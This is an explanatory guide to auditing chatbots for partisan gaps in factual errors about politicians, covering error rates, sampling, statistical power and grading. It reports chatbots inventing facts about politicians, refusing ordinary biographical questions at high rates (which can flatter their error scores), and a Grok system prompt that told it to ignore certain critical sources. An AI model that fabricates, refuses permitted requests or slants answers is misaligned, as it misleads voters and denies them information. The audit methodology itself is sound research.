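# Measuring whether AI models make more factual errors about one party's politicians than another's

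## What it means for a chatbot to treat politicians unequally

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok get some answers about politicians wrong. A chatbot may invent a fact about a senator, decline to discuss a candidate, describe one party leader more warmly than another, or leave out something a voter would want to know. It treats the parties unequally if these failures affect one party's politicians more often than another's. Researchers look for unequal treatment with an audit, a systematic test of an AI system's outputs that an outsider or the system's developer can run. The auditor asks the chatbot the same kinds of questions about politicians from each party, checks the answers against a record and compares the results.

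The audience for these answers is still fairly small. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from October 2026. About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them to find information about that year's elections. Fingerlakes1.com (2026) gives more of the survey's results. Among that 8%, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 65% wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers. The last group is about one in twenty American adults. Adults under 50 were more likely to use chatbots for election information (11%) than older adults (4%).

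Broader survey questions produce higher estimates of chatbot use. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 US adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) covers news in general and reports that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier.

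### Where false statements come from

Each chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and facts that recur in the text affect those numbers. When a user asks where a senator went to law school, a model working from memory produces a likely continuation of the question rather than looking up the answer in a record. That continuation is usually correct if the training text mentioned the fact many times. If the text mentioned it once or never, the model can still name a law school just as fluently.

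In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none was right.

Their explanation has two parts, one statistical and one about incentives. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. Kalai and colleagues show that, after its first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should give false answers on at least about 20% of birthdays. The incentives come from the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these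 award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing, and developers tune their models to score well. For politicians, the statistical part means that a model is more likely to invent facts about a little-known state legislator than about a president, whatever their parties.

Many chatbots can also search the web and answer from the pages they find, which leads to errors with different causes. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou describe asking six chatbots 2,100 questions about the day's BBC news and sorting the 1,497 wrong answers by type. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot didn't find a relevant page. In another 32.7%, it answered from a page on a related subject with different facts. When a chatbot found the right page, it almost always answered correctly.

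A mistake about a politician can be small. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit of how four leading chatbots handle news, reports that Claude credited two quotations about the Democrats' social-media presence to Representative Raul Grijalva. He had died months earlier, and NPR had attributed the words to Adelita Grijalva.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a user asks whether a certain senator has ever faced an ethics investigation. The chatbot might describe an investigation that never took place, which is a false statement and, because the model presents it as true, also a fabrication (often called a "hallucination"). It might decline to answer, which is a refusal. It might report a real investigation accurately but in contemptuous language, which is a matter of tone. Or it might give a pleasant, accurate account of the senator's career but leave out a real investigation, which is an omission.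 An audit can compare two parties on any of these outcomes, and each requires its own grading method.

Omissions can outnumber false statements. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tested six models on questions about voting rules in ten US states. It coded inaccurate, outdated, incomplete and declined answers separately. Of the answers to ordinary voter questions in English, 6% were inaccurate and 6% outdated, while 16% were basically correct but unclear or missing something the voter needed, such as a deadline. The questions were about procedure, not politicians, but an auditor who counted only false statements about politicians could miss just as many omissions.

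A gap between parties on one outcome does not imply a gap on another, because the outcomes have partly separate causes. Thin coverage leads to wrong dates and jobs. Refusals depend heavily on which subjects a company has trained its model to avoid, and a model can pick up a warm or cold tone from its training text while getting every fact right. Forum AI scored accuracy and neutrality separately across 12,542 responses and found that a chatbot's error rate did not indicate which way it leaned. ChatGPT had the fewest responses with a factual error, about 9%, yet its neutrality failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right. Claude's failures also leaned left, 13 times as often as right, but 41% of its responses contained an error. Grok had a similar error rate, 43%, but its neutrality failures leaned right. Forum AI graded with AI judges that agreed with its panel of experts 86% of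 the time, so the exact figures deserve some caution. They also compare chatbots with one another, not the treatment of Democrats with the treatment of Republicans.

Refusals can make a comparison of false statements misleading. A model that declines the harder questions about one party will make fewer false statements about that party's politicians because it says less about them. Whether this looks like better or worse treatment depends on how the auditor calculates the error rate.

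### Two error rates and the party gap

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced a test of short factual questions, SimpleQA, that sorts every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two error rates follow from these three counts:

- The error rate per question is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions asked, refusals included.
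- The error rate per answer is the number of wrong answers divided by the questions the model answered, with refusals left out.

The error rate per answer equals the error rate per question divided by the share of questions the model answered, so the two are equal only when the model never refuses or never errs. They can differ widely. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, got 5.1% of the SimpleQA questions right and 19.6% wrong, and did not attempt the rest. Its error rate was therefore about 20% per question and about 79% per answer.

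The party gap is the difference between two parties on one stated measure. Imagine an audit that asks a chatbot 100 questions about politicians of Party A and 100 comparable questions about politicians of Party B, with these results:

| | Party A | Party B | Party gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Refusals | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| Error rate per question | 10/100 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% | 0 points |
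| Error rate per answer | 10/90 = 11.1% | 10/70 = 14.3% | +3.2 points |

Both rates are correct, and they suit different purposes. Someone who picks one of the questions at random has a 10% chance of getting a false answer, for either party. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have needs the rate per answer, which is one in nine for Party A and one in seven for Party B. The plainest difference in the table is that users get 20 fewer correct answers about Party B, which neither rate shows. The rates also don't show what the chatbot would have said in reply to the questions it refused, so an auditor can only put bounds on that.

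A third measure reverses the order. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly. In the example, this is 10/20, or 50%, for Party A and 10/40, or 25%, for Party B. Party B's rate is lower because, when the model fails to produce the right answer, it more often declines to answer questions about that party. A supporter of Party B could therefore complain of a higher error rate per answer, a supporter of Party A could complain of a hallucination rate twice as high, and the company could reply that the error rate per question is identical. All three claims would accurately describe the same 200 responses. An audit that publishes the three raw counts for each party lets readers calculate all of these rates.

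Refusals have this effect in real data too. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about a wide range of entities, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave a sound response 38.8% of the time. Llama gave a false response 30.0% of the time and Gemma 58.7%, but Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on fewer than 3%. Excluding abstentions, the error rates are roughly 44% and 60%, so the gap shrinks from about 29 points to about 17. The same could happen when comparing two parties within a single model.

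Both parties' error rates also have to come from the same audit. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported Forum AI's finding that nearly 36% of answers to election questions contained at least one factual error. A month later, de la Fuente and colleagues reported a comparable figure of 12%, even with outdated answers included. Forum AI counted a response as faulty if it contained a single false detail, and the two groups asked different questions of partly different models. Comparing one party's error rate from the first audit with the other party's from the second therefore wouldn't show whether chatbots treat the parties unequally.

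### Gap, cause and intent

People who argue about biased chatbots often conflate three claims that each need a different kind of evidence: that the error rates for two parties differ, that the model causes the difference, and that somebody intended it.

The claim that the rates differ is statistical. To support it, an auditor needs comparable questions about politicians chosen by a fixed rule, graders who apply the same standard to both parties, and enough answers to rule out chance. The imaginary audit above would not have enough answers, because with only 90 and 70 of them, a gap of 3.2 points could easily be luck. A chatbot's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once per model and language, and they warn readers to treat differences between models as only indicative. According to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The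 Answers Can Vary by User*, Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers studying chatbots' answers about the 2026 elections thought it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systemic bias or accuracy.

The model causes the gap in errors if it handles a politician differently because of party, with everything else equal. Often other factors differ too. One party may have more newcomers in the sample, with less written about them, or the web search may return poorer pages about its members. An auditor can test whether such differences explain the gap by comparing politicians who match in office, seniority and coverage, by running the same questions with web search switched off, or by changing only the politician's name in an otherwise identical text (a name swap).

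Suzgun and Zou's study compared languages, not parties, but it shows that the obvious explanation for an accuracy gap can be wrong. The six chatbots averaged 79.3% accuracy on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% on the other five services. When the researchers sorted the errors, they traced the gap to search rather than to poor reading of Hindi. The chatbots often failed to find the Hindi article and answered from an English page on the same broad topic. Sorting errors is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one factor at a time, but it pointed to a different fault and so to a different repair. Hindi speakers were still getting worse answers, whatever the cause. Similarly, a party gap that comes entirely from thin coverage would still leave voters worse informed about one party, even though the model had no preference between them.

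Error rates alone cannot establish intent. The evidence has to come from instructions, internal messages, training guidelines or testimony. In February 2025, users of Grok found such evidence in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. One line told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns xAI, the company that makes Grok. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction, said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and said the company had reversed it. The writer's intention was plain without any measurement, though the claim that the employee acted alone rests on Babuschkin's word. The instruction alone does not show how many of Grok's answers it changed.

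This distinction has since come to matter in American policy. Under an executive order of July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a language model's outputs. Because the order specifies intent, a large and carefully measured party gap would not be enough to show a breach. The order also exempts judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user". xAI lets users read Grok's system prompts, so even an instruction as blunt as the one from February might qualify.

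## Choosing the politicians, the questions and the sample size

Whether a chatbot shows a party gap can depend on which politicians are on the list. Models make more errors about little-known politicians, so a party whose listed politicians are less well known will have a higher error rate even when party itself has no effect on the model's accuracy. An auditor therefore starts with a sampling frame, the list of everyone who could appear in the audit, and a rule for drawing names from it.

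### Which politicians to include

The most complete list to sample from is a full roster, such as every member of Congress on a chosen date, which gives the auditor no say over individual names. Most people on it are obscure outside their own districts, so error rates tend to be higher than for party leaders. Official rosters can still leave people out. In *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata*, Haider, Cypionka and Teich (2026) matched everyone who spoke in the Bundestag from 1949 to 2021 to entries in Wikidata, an open database of facts. The parliament's own directory omits the 12.5% of these 4,325 speakers who were not elected members, including members of the government who held no seat. An audit built on that directory would probably miss more politicians from governing parties than from the opposition.

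A random sample from the roster costs less and gives the same result on average, with more noise. Auditors can also stratify the sample by drawing a set number of people from each office. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note*, did this to test a system that extracts politicians' biographies from the web, using 198 American politicians split equally among Cabinet members, governors and members of Congress. That split suited their test, but it would distort a comparison of parties. A Cabinet comes almost entirely from the president's party, so about a third of the sample would be senior figures from one side. A party audit needs to sample equal numbers from each party within each office and leave out offices that only one party holds.

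A list of famous names is quicker to assemble. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) used one to study refusals and omissions. The list began with 88,937 historical figures. Requirements such as a recent birth date and a Wikipedia article in all six official UN languages cut it to 3,991, and keeping only people in political occupations cut it to 2,371. Few first-term members of Congress have articles in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Error rates from such a list are therefore likely to be too low for politicians in general, and the list would miss any gap between the parties' backbenchers.

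The 3,991 names come from *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), which discarded 14.26% of the answers because the model had refused or its description did not match Wikipedia well enough. It then dropped a further 6.12% of prompts because fewer than half of the models still had a valid answer, a sign that the person was too obscure in that language. This filtering is reasonable in a study of models' opinions, but the discarded answers matter most in an audit of errors.

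An auditor can also let the model supply the politicians' names. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 100 million statements extracted from GPT-4.1 by asking it about one subject, then about everyone and everything named in the reply, and so on. The statements included 11,781 party memberships for Democrats and 9,452 for Republicans. Favourable facts, such as awards, were about equally common, at 0.359 per Democrat and 0.361 per Republican. Unfavourable facts, such as convictions, were slightly more common for Republicans, at 0.0056 per politician against 0.0042, but each rate is based on only about 50 statements. Without adjusting for the number of politicians in each party, the counts would have suggested that the model favoured Democrats. The figures include both true and false statements, and the method misses politicians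 the model never mentions, about whom it would probably make the most errors.

### Newcomers, incumbents and challengers

Even with a full roster, the two parties' politicians can differ in ways that affect error rates. Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026) reports the result of the November election. The party held 214 seats before the election, so at least 44 House Democrats will be new in January 2027. If a model's training ended before the election, its training text describes many of them only as candidates, if it mentions them at all. A higher error rate for House Democrats that month could come entirely from the newcomers. To guard against this, auditors can record each politician's office, years of service and incumbency, then compare the parties within groups that share these traits. The amount written about each person also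 matters but is harder to match.

Candidates who have never held office need a separate sampling frame, usually the official ballot lists. They have no votes in the legislature and often no official biography, so some kinds of question do not apply to them. An incumbent and the main challenger usually come from different parties, so if one party defends most of the seats in a sample of close races, a model that is more accurate about incumbents will make more errors about the other party.

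A model can confuse politicians who share a name. Two Republicans called Mike Rogers have served in the House, one from Alabama and one from Michigan, and an accurate biography of the wrong one would count as many errors. Zhu and colleagues identified each person by full name, birth year, nationality and known offices before searching. Audit questions can include similar details, as long as they use the same form for every politician.

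### Assigning politicians to factions

An auditor needs a written rule for assigning party labels, even in a two-party system. In 2026 two independent senators sat with the Democrats, and the auditor has to decide before seeing any answers whether to count them as Democrats. The choice of label can also change which party is largest. When the speakers in the Wikidata entries that Haider and colleagues collected are labelled by party membership, the Social Democrats are largest, with 34.0% of speakers against 32.7% for the Christian Democrats. When they are labelled by parliamentary group, the Christian Democrats are largest, with 34.5% against 29.4%, partly because Wikidata records a group for only 73% of speakers.

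Factions within a party are harder to define. One method uses roll-call scores, which place legislators on a scale by how they vote. DW-NOMINATE, the best-known score for Congress, covers every member with a voting record, and an auditor could define a party's moderates as the third of its members nearest the centre. A known weakness is that the score can't easily separate centrists who vote against their party from members on its flank who do the same, so some left-wing Democrats, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, appear more moderate than they are.

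Caucus membership reflects a politician's own choice, but caucuses overlap. Some House Democrats belong to both the Congressional Progressive Caucus and the centrist New Democrat Coalition. The conservative House Freedom Caucus also does not publish a full list of members. Researchers cannot use caucuses or roll-call votes to classify a candidate who has never served.

Outside the United States, researchers often rely on expert surveys, in which political scientists place whole parties on numerical scales, or on coded manifestos. A party's position on such a scale does not show where each of its politicians stands. The scales can also mislead, as Attia and Chudziak (2026) found in *Knowing Which, Not How Much* when they used data from the Manifesto Project, which records how much of each manifesto concerns each topic. Its category "Economic Goals" holds only general statements that do not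 fit a more specific category. A party with a detailed economic programme therefore scores low on it, and an auditor who relied on the category's name would misclassify that party.

Any of these rules is defensible if the auditor chooses it, and the date on which it applies, before collecting answers. An auditor who tries all of them afterwards can usually find one that produces a gap between the parties.

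### More than two parties

In a multiparty system, comparing left with right can hide a real pattern. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested whether models corrected false claims built into questions about German politics. Where a GPT model firmly knew the truth, it corrected the false claim most often for the far-right AfD (56.94%) and next most often for Die Linke (51.58%), at the opposite end of the spectrum. Averaging each of these parties with the moderate parties on its side would hide the higher correction rates at both extremes.

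Reporting each party separately is the safer design. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) covered seven German and eight Dutch parties, chosen for their seats in parliament and national relevance. It treated the Dutch results as a separate replication because the two countries' parties are not comparable. In some tests, it also replaced party names with neutral labels such as "Party A" without changing the evidence given to the model. Differences between parties shifted when the labels changed, which suggests that the model's prior associations with the parties are one cause.

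### Types of question

An open request for a biography is closest to what many users type. Noels and colleagues used a single prompt, "Tell me about [Person X]", and collected 156,486 responses. They marked 8.8% as hallucinations, meaning that the response as a whole did not broadly match the person's Wikipedia page. A biography with one wrong date could therefore pass. An open request also doesn't set the length of the response, so a model may give thirty facts about one senator and only five, all easy to get right, about another. The number of errors per biography therefore partly reflects length.

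A question about a single attribute, such as a birthplace or law school, has one right answer and is easy to grade if a record exists. Haider and colleagues found a date of birth in Wikidata for nearly every Bundestag speaker, but a place of education for only 24%. An auditor who asked about education only where Wikidata could confirm the answer would test an unrepresentative quarter of the speakers, which might contain more of one party's politicians.

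A model can often answer questions about votes correctly from party membership alone, by answering that the politician voted with the party. If Party A's members voted against their party on 5% of the chosen votes and Party B's on 10%, these answers would be wrong twice as often for Party B, even though the model used the same method for both. The auditor can prevent this by including the same share of dissenting votes for each party.

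Scandals are the most sensitive subject and the hardest to balance, since real investigations aren't split evenly between the parties. One solution is to ask the model whether each politician in the sample has been investigated, including the majority who never were. The auditor can then report, for each party, how often the model invents a scandal and how often it misses a real one.

The form of a question can matter as much as its subject. Attia and Chudziak asked seven models about four Japanese and four South Korean parties. When asked which of a country's four parties gave an issue the most emphasis, the models were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for always naming the same party. When asked to rate one named party's emphasis on the issue on a four-level scale, they were right 22.4% of the time, below the 37.9% they would have scored by always giving the same answer. The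 models could often pick the party that emphasized an issue most but couldn't reliably place a party on the scale, so error rates from the two forms of question are not interchangeable.

Researchers have to ask the same questions about both parties' politicians, in the same proportions. Suppose a model errs on 20% of scandal questions and 4% of questions about dates and jobs, whatever the party. If scandals make up 10% of the questions about Party A and 30% of those about Party B, the error rates will be 5.6% and 8.8%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points that comes entirely from the mix of questions. *Large Language models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when it measured how well models could predict the texts of different parties. Longer texts were easier to predict, and text lengths differed greatly between parties, so it selected texts to give each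 party a similar spread of lengths.

### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

A chatbot's answers vary with the wording of a question and from one attempt to the next. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separated the sources of this variation. In his safety and ideology examples, conventional standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that also accounted for changes in prompt wording, AI grader and other settings. Asking more questions does not remove the error from using only one wording.

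Even a small effect from prompt wording can matter. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt. That spread is not much smaller than the two-point gap between parties that an auditor might be looking for. Using the same wordings for both parties cancels out any shift that affects them equally. But a wording may still produce more errors about one party, and the auditor can measure that only by using several wordings.

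With a limited budget, new questions usually reduce error more than repeats do. On MMLU, Messing found that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on new questions and, once those ran out, on new wordings. Repeats help more in an example from Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, running each one a second time cuts the variance by a third, and more runs can cut it by at most two-thirds. Repeats are most useful in an audit that has already covered the whole roster and has few good questions left to add.

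Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output, and setting it to zero does not replace asking each question several times. Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under study. For example, a model that would answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time would always get it right at a temperature of zero.

### How many questions

Suppose a model's true error rate per question is 5% for one party and 7% for the other. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when no difference exists. The number of independent questions needed for each party is

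n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much right-or-wrong scores vary. The last term is the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions. Higher error rates also increase the number needed, and telling 40% from 42% takes about 9,500 questions per party. If the auditor wants the error rate per answer and the model declines a fifth of the questions, getting 2,200 answers takes about 2,750 questions.

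Miller's own formula has the same structure but applies to two models answering identical questions. In his example, 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference, partly because the same questions tend to be hard for both models and pairing the answers removes that shared variation. A party audit compares different people, so it can reduce its sample size this way only if it matches politicians from the two parties in pairs.

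The figure of 2,200 questions also assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same politician aren't. If a model confuses a representative with a namesake, it may get the birthplace, the law school and the previous job wrong together. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per politician and ρ is the correlation between errors about the same person. With 20 questions per politician and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The auditor then needs about 6,400 questions per party, covering 320 politicians.

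| Questions per politician | Design effect | Questions per party | Politicians per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3,100 | 620 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 6,400 | 320 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 24,100 | 240 |

Neither party has 320 members of Congress. In January 2027 the Democrats will have about 314, counting the independents who sit with them, and the Republicans will have about 220. Asking more questions about each politician can't make up for the shortfall, because at this correlation the audit always needs at least about 220 politicians per party. With 220 per party and 20 questions about each, the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect is about 2.5 points. An auditor who wants more precision has to add governors, state legislators or candidates. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, which a small pilot can check.

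After the audit, the analysis has to allow for the same grouping. A clustered standard error adjusts the ordinary one for how far answers about the same politician tend to be right or wrong together. In real tests with grouped questions, Miller found that the clustered error was 1.1 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, 1.9 times on MGSM and just over three times on DROP. In the example above it would be about 1.7 times, the square root of 2.9. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, does these calculations.

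Reworded and repeated questions belong in the same cluster as the originals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, with all their wordings, rather than individual wordings. In a party audit, the simplest equivalent is to calculate one error rate for each politician and compare the parties' averages.

### When the roster is the whole population

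If an auditor asks about every member of Congress, whether sampling error still applies may depend on which kind of accuracy the auditor wants to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two kinds in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. As Executive Gov summarises it, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions.

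If the claim covers only these members and these 20 questions, the only uncertainty from the model is variation between runs, and enough repeats can establish even a tiny gap. If the 20 questions represent everything a voter might ask, the choice of questions adds uncertainty. A claim that the model treats politicians differently because of their party should also hold for the next Congress, so the current members are only one possible group and the full clustered calculation applies.

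A permutation test is a useful check on whether a gap in error rates is related to party. The auditor shuffles the party labels among the politicians several thousand times and recalculates the gap each time. If a fifth of the shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the real gap could easily reflect which individuals happen to be in each party.

### Many comparisons and claims of no gap

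Seven parties form 21 pairs. If no two parties differed and the tests were independent, an auditor using the 5% level would still have a 66% chance of finding at least one statistically significant gap. Comparing several chatbots, outcomes or types of question raises the same problem. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which for 21 pairs nearly doubles the sample needed. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* used a Kruskal-Wallis test, a single test of whether any party differs from the others. An auditor can also name one main comparison in advance and label the rest exploratory. Peters and colleagues highlighted only differences of at least 20 points, which they describe as a reporting rule, not a test of significance.

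The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof of equal treatment. If an audit uses 100 independent questions per party and the model makes five errors on each side, the measured gap is zero, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about five percentage points in one party's favour to five in the other's. A company could get a reassuring result like this simply by running a small audit.

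To support a claim of "no gap", the auditor needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the auditor sets a margin, which is the largest gap that would be too small to matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also fixes its bounds in advance. The test supports the claim only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. When both true error rates are 5%, a margin of two percentage points requires about 2,000 independent questions per party for an 80% chance of passing the test. With the clustering assumed above, this rises to about 5,900 questions about 295 politicians per party. A margin of one point requires four times as many questions, which means nearly 1,200 politicians per party.

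## Deciding what counts as an error

Every calculation so far assumes that someone has already marked the chatbot's answers right or wrong. A biography of a senator is harder to mark than a short answer, because it can contain thirty or forty claims, and Democrats and Republicans may disagree about whether some of them are true. The grader, whether a person or a model, can also be stricter about one party's politicians than the other's. The audit would then show a party gap even if the chatbot made errors at the same rate for both parties.

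### Grading a biography

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a way of grading long answers that later tests have adopted. It has four steps:

1. The grader splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The sentence "She served two terms as mayor before she entered the Senate in 2019" yields at least three: she was a mayor, she served two terms, and she entered the Senate in 2019.
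2. The grader looks up each atomic fact in a reference source, the record against which the audit checks the model's statements. Min and colleagues used the English Wikipedia.
3. The grader labels each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the question.
4. The auditor calculates the share of facts in each answer that the source supports, then averages these shares over all the answers, leaving out refusals.

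About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a grader who marked whole sentences would have to call many of them half right. Splitting sentences into atomic facts also affects the error count. If the senator in the example was never a mayor, one invention produces two false facts. The auditor therefore needs to split both parties' biographies by the same rules.

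Min and colleagues hired freelancers to grade biographies of 183 people, at about $4 per biography. Two freelancers labelling the same material agreed 88–96% of the time, depending on which model had written it. An automated version, which uses a language model to split the biographies into claims and check them, estimated the overall score with an error of less than 2%. That is accurate enough to rank models that differ widely, but it is less reassuring when the party gap may be only two percentage points, because grading mistakes that cancel out over a whole test may not cancel out within each party.

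Answer length also affects the error rate. Facts late in a biography were wrong more often than facts near the beginning, so a chatbot that writes longer biographies of one party's politicians will tend to have a higher share of errors about them. The averaging method can add to this effect. Suppose a model writes one biography with 40 facts, 2 of them wrong, and another with 5 facts, 1 of them wrong. Averaging the two shares, as Min and colleagues do, gives an error rate of 12.5%. Pooling all 45 facts, which is how *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes the calculation, gives 6.7%. An auditor can use either method, but has to choose before seeing the results.

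### HALoGEN's three scores

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, applied the same approach to nine kinds of task, including biographies, and added measures that take account of refusals. Let R be 1 if the model answers a prompt and 0 if it refuses. Let f be the share of atomic facts in an answer that the reference source does not support. For prompts that a model ought to answer, the three scores are:

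- Response ratio = the average of R over all prompts
- Hallucination score = the average of f over the prompts the model answered
- Utility score = the average of R × (1 − f) over all prompts

A model should refuse some prompts, such as a request to describe a famous meeting between two people whose lives never overlapped. For these prompts, the utility score is the share that the model refused.

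The hallucination score is the long-answer equivalent of the error rate per answer, and refusals can make it misleading in the same way. In the biography task, Llama-2 70B had a better hallucination score than the smaller Llama-2 13B (0.34 against 0.51) but a worse utility score (0.43 against 0.49), because it refused 35% of the requests and the smaller model refused almost none.

The utility score also contains a value judgement, because it gives a refusal zero, the same as an answer in which every fact is false. Anyone who thinks an invented criminal conviction is worse than no answer would reject that weighting. An audit comparing parties can avoid the argument by publishing the response ratio and the hallucination score separately.

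Language models do much of the grading in HALoGEN. To check them, Ravichander and colleagues labelled 100 items by hand from each of three tasks. The automatic graders agreed with people on 91% of items from summaries, 92% from simplified texts and 83% from answers about impossible historical meetings. With 100 items per task, each figure could be off by five to seven points. For biographies, the task closest to a party audit, the researchers relied on the accuracy figures in FActScore. None of these checks compared political parties, and an agreement rate doesn't show which way a grader errs.

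### The limits of the reference source

"Not supported" does not always mean "false". Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, that their graders had labelled as not supported. Only 13 contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven conflicted with the page as a whole, often because the page left out something it would probably have included if true. Five were subjective, three were the graders' mistakes, one involved a point on which Wikipedia was inconsistent, and one was irrelevant.

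Wikipedia leaves out many true facts about politicians. Zhu and colleagues' biography system, which searches the open web, recovered substantially more verified information about American politicians and about ministers from 36 countries than their Wikipedia pages contained. If one party has more newcomers with short Wikipedia articles, a grader who relies on Wikipedia will mark more true statements about that party as errors.

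To guard against this, the grader can label statements that the source contradicts separately from those it doesn't mention. The auditor can then look up the unmentioned ones in official records, such as roll calls for votes and court files for convictions. The choice of source still affects the result. Ravichander and colleagues fixed a single source for each task and acknowledge that another source could lead to different verdicts.

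Human graders miss things as well. Zhu and colleagues gave language models the same online profiles of Chinese officials that trained research assistants had used to record the officials' careers. The two best models found 9–10 percentage points more of the true career events than the assistants did, and the best one cost about $0.13 per official, against an estimated $6.25 for a person. A grader who overlooks the relevant line in a long article will mark a true statement as unsupported, and this is more likely for politicians with long careers.

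### Settled and contested claims

FActScore assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because biographies mostly meet this condition, and HALoGEN leaves out tasks that call for an opinion. Political answers often don't meet it. A birth date, a vote or a criminal conviction is a settled fact because supporters of both parties would accept the record of it. Whether a remark was racist or a policy was a failure is contested, and a grader's answer may depend on their politics.

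Many claims combine checkable facts with contested judgments. In July 2025, President Trump said, "I've stopped six wars." The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact rated this mostly false. A critique from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, calls the rating a difference of opinion, because nobody can establish what would have happened without Trump. A grader could still check whether fighting stopped in each of the six conflicts, but how much credit Trump deserves is contested.

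Attribution can turn a contested claim into one that a grader can check. PerplexityAI copied a journalist's prediction that an actor's achievements would prove "heroic" and presented it as part of the actor's biography, so the graders marked it as unsupported. If the chatbot had named the journalist, the sentence would have been an accurate report of the journalist's opinion. Similarly, a grader can verify that a civil rights group called a senator's remark racist without deciding whether it was.

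The simplest policy is to grade only settled facts. This makes the results easier to defend, but it can miss the statements that voters would care about most. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims about settled facts for each party's politicians and gets 50 wrong for each party. It also presents 20 contested criticisms of Party A's politicians as fact, and 80 of Party B's. An audit of settled facts alone would show no gap. The restriction can also affect the parties unequally. If one party's scandal ended in a conviction and the other's never reached a court, the audit would cover claims about the first but exclude many claims about the second.

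A grader can count contested claims without deciding whether they are true, by marking each one as contested and recording whether the chatbot attributed it to someone. The auditor then reports, for each party, how many contested claims the chatbot stated as fact. Graders still have to agree on which claims are contested, which is one reason to recruit them from both sides.

FActScore also gives every fact equal weight, so an invented fraud conviction counts the same as a birth year that is off by one. If most of the facts in a biography are dates and job titles, a model could invent crimes much more often for one party's politicians and the overall error rates may barely differ. Reporting error rates separately for each type of fact would show the difference.

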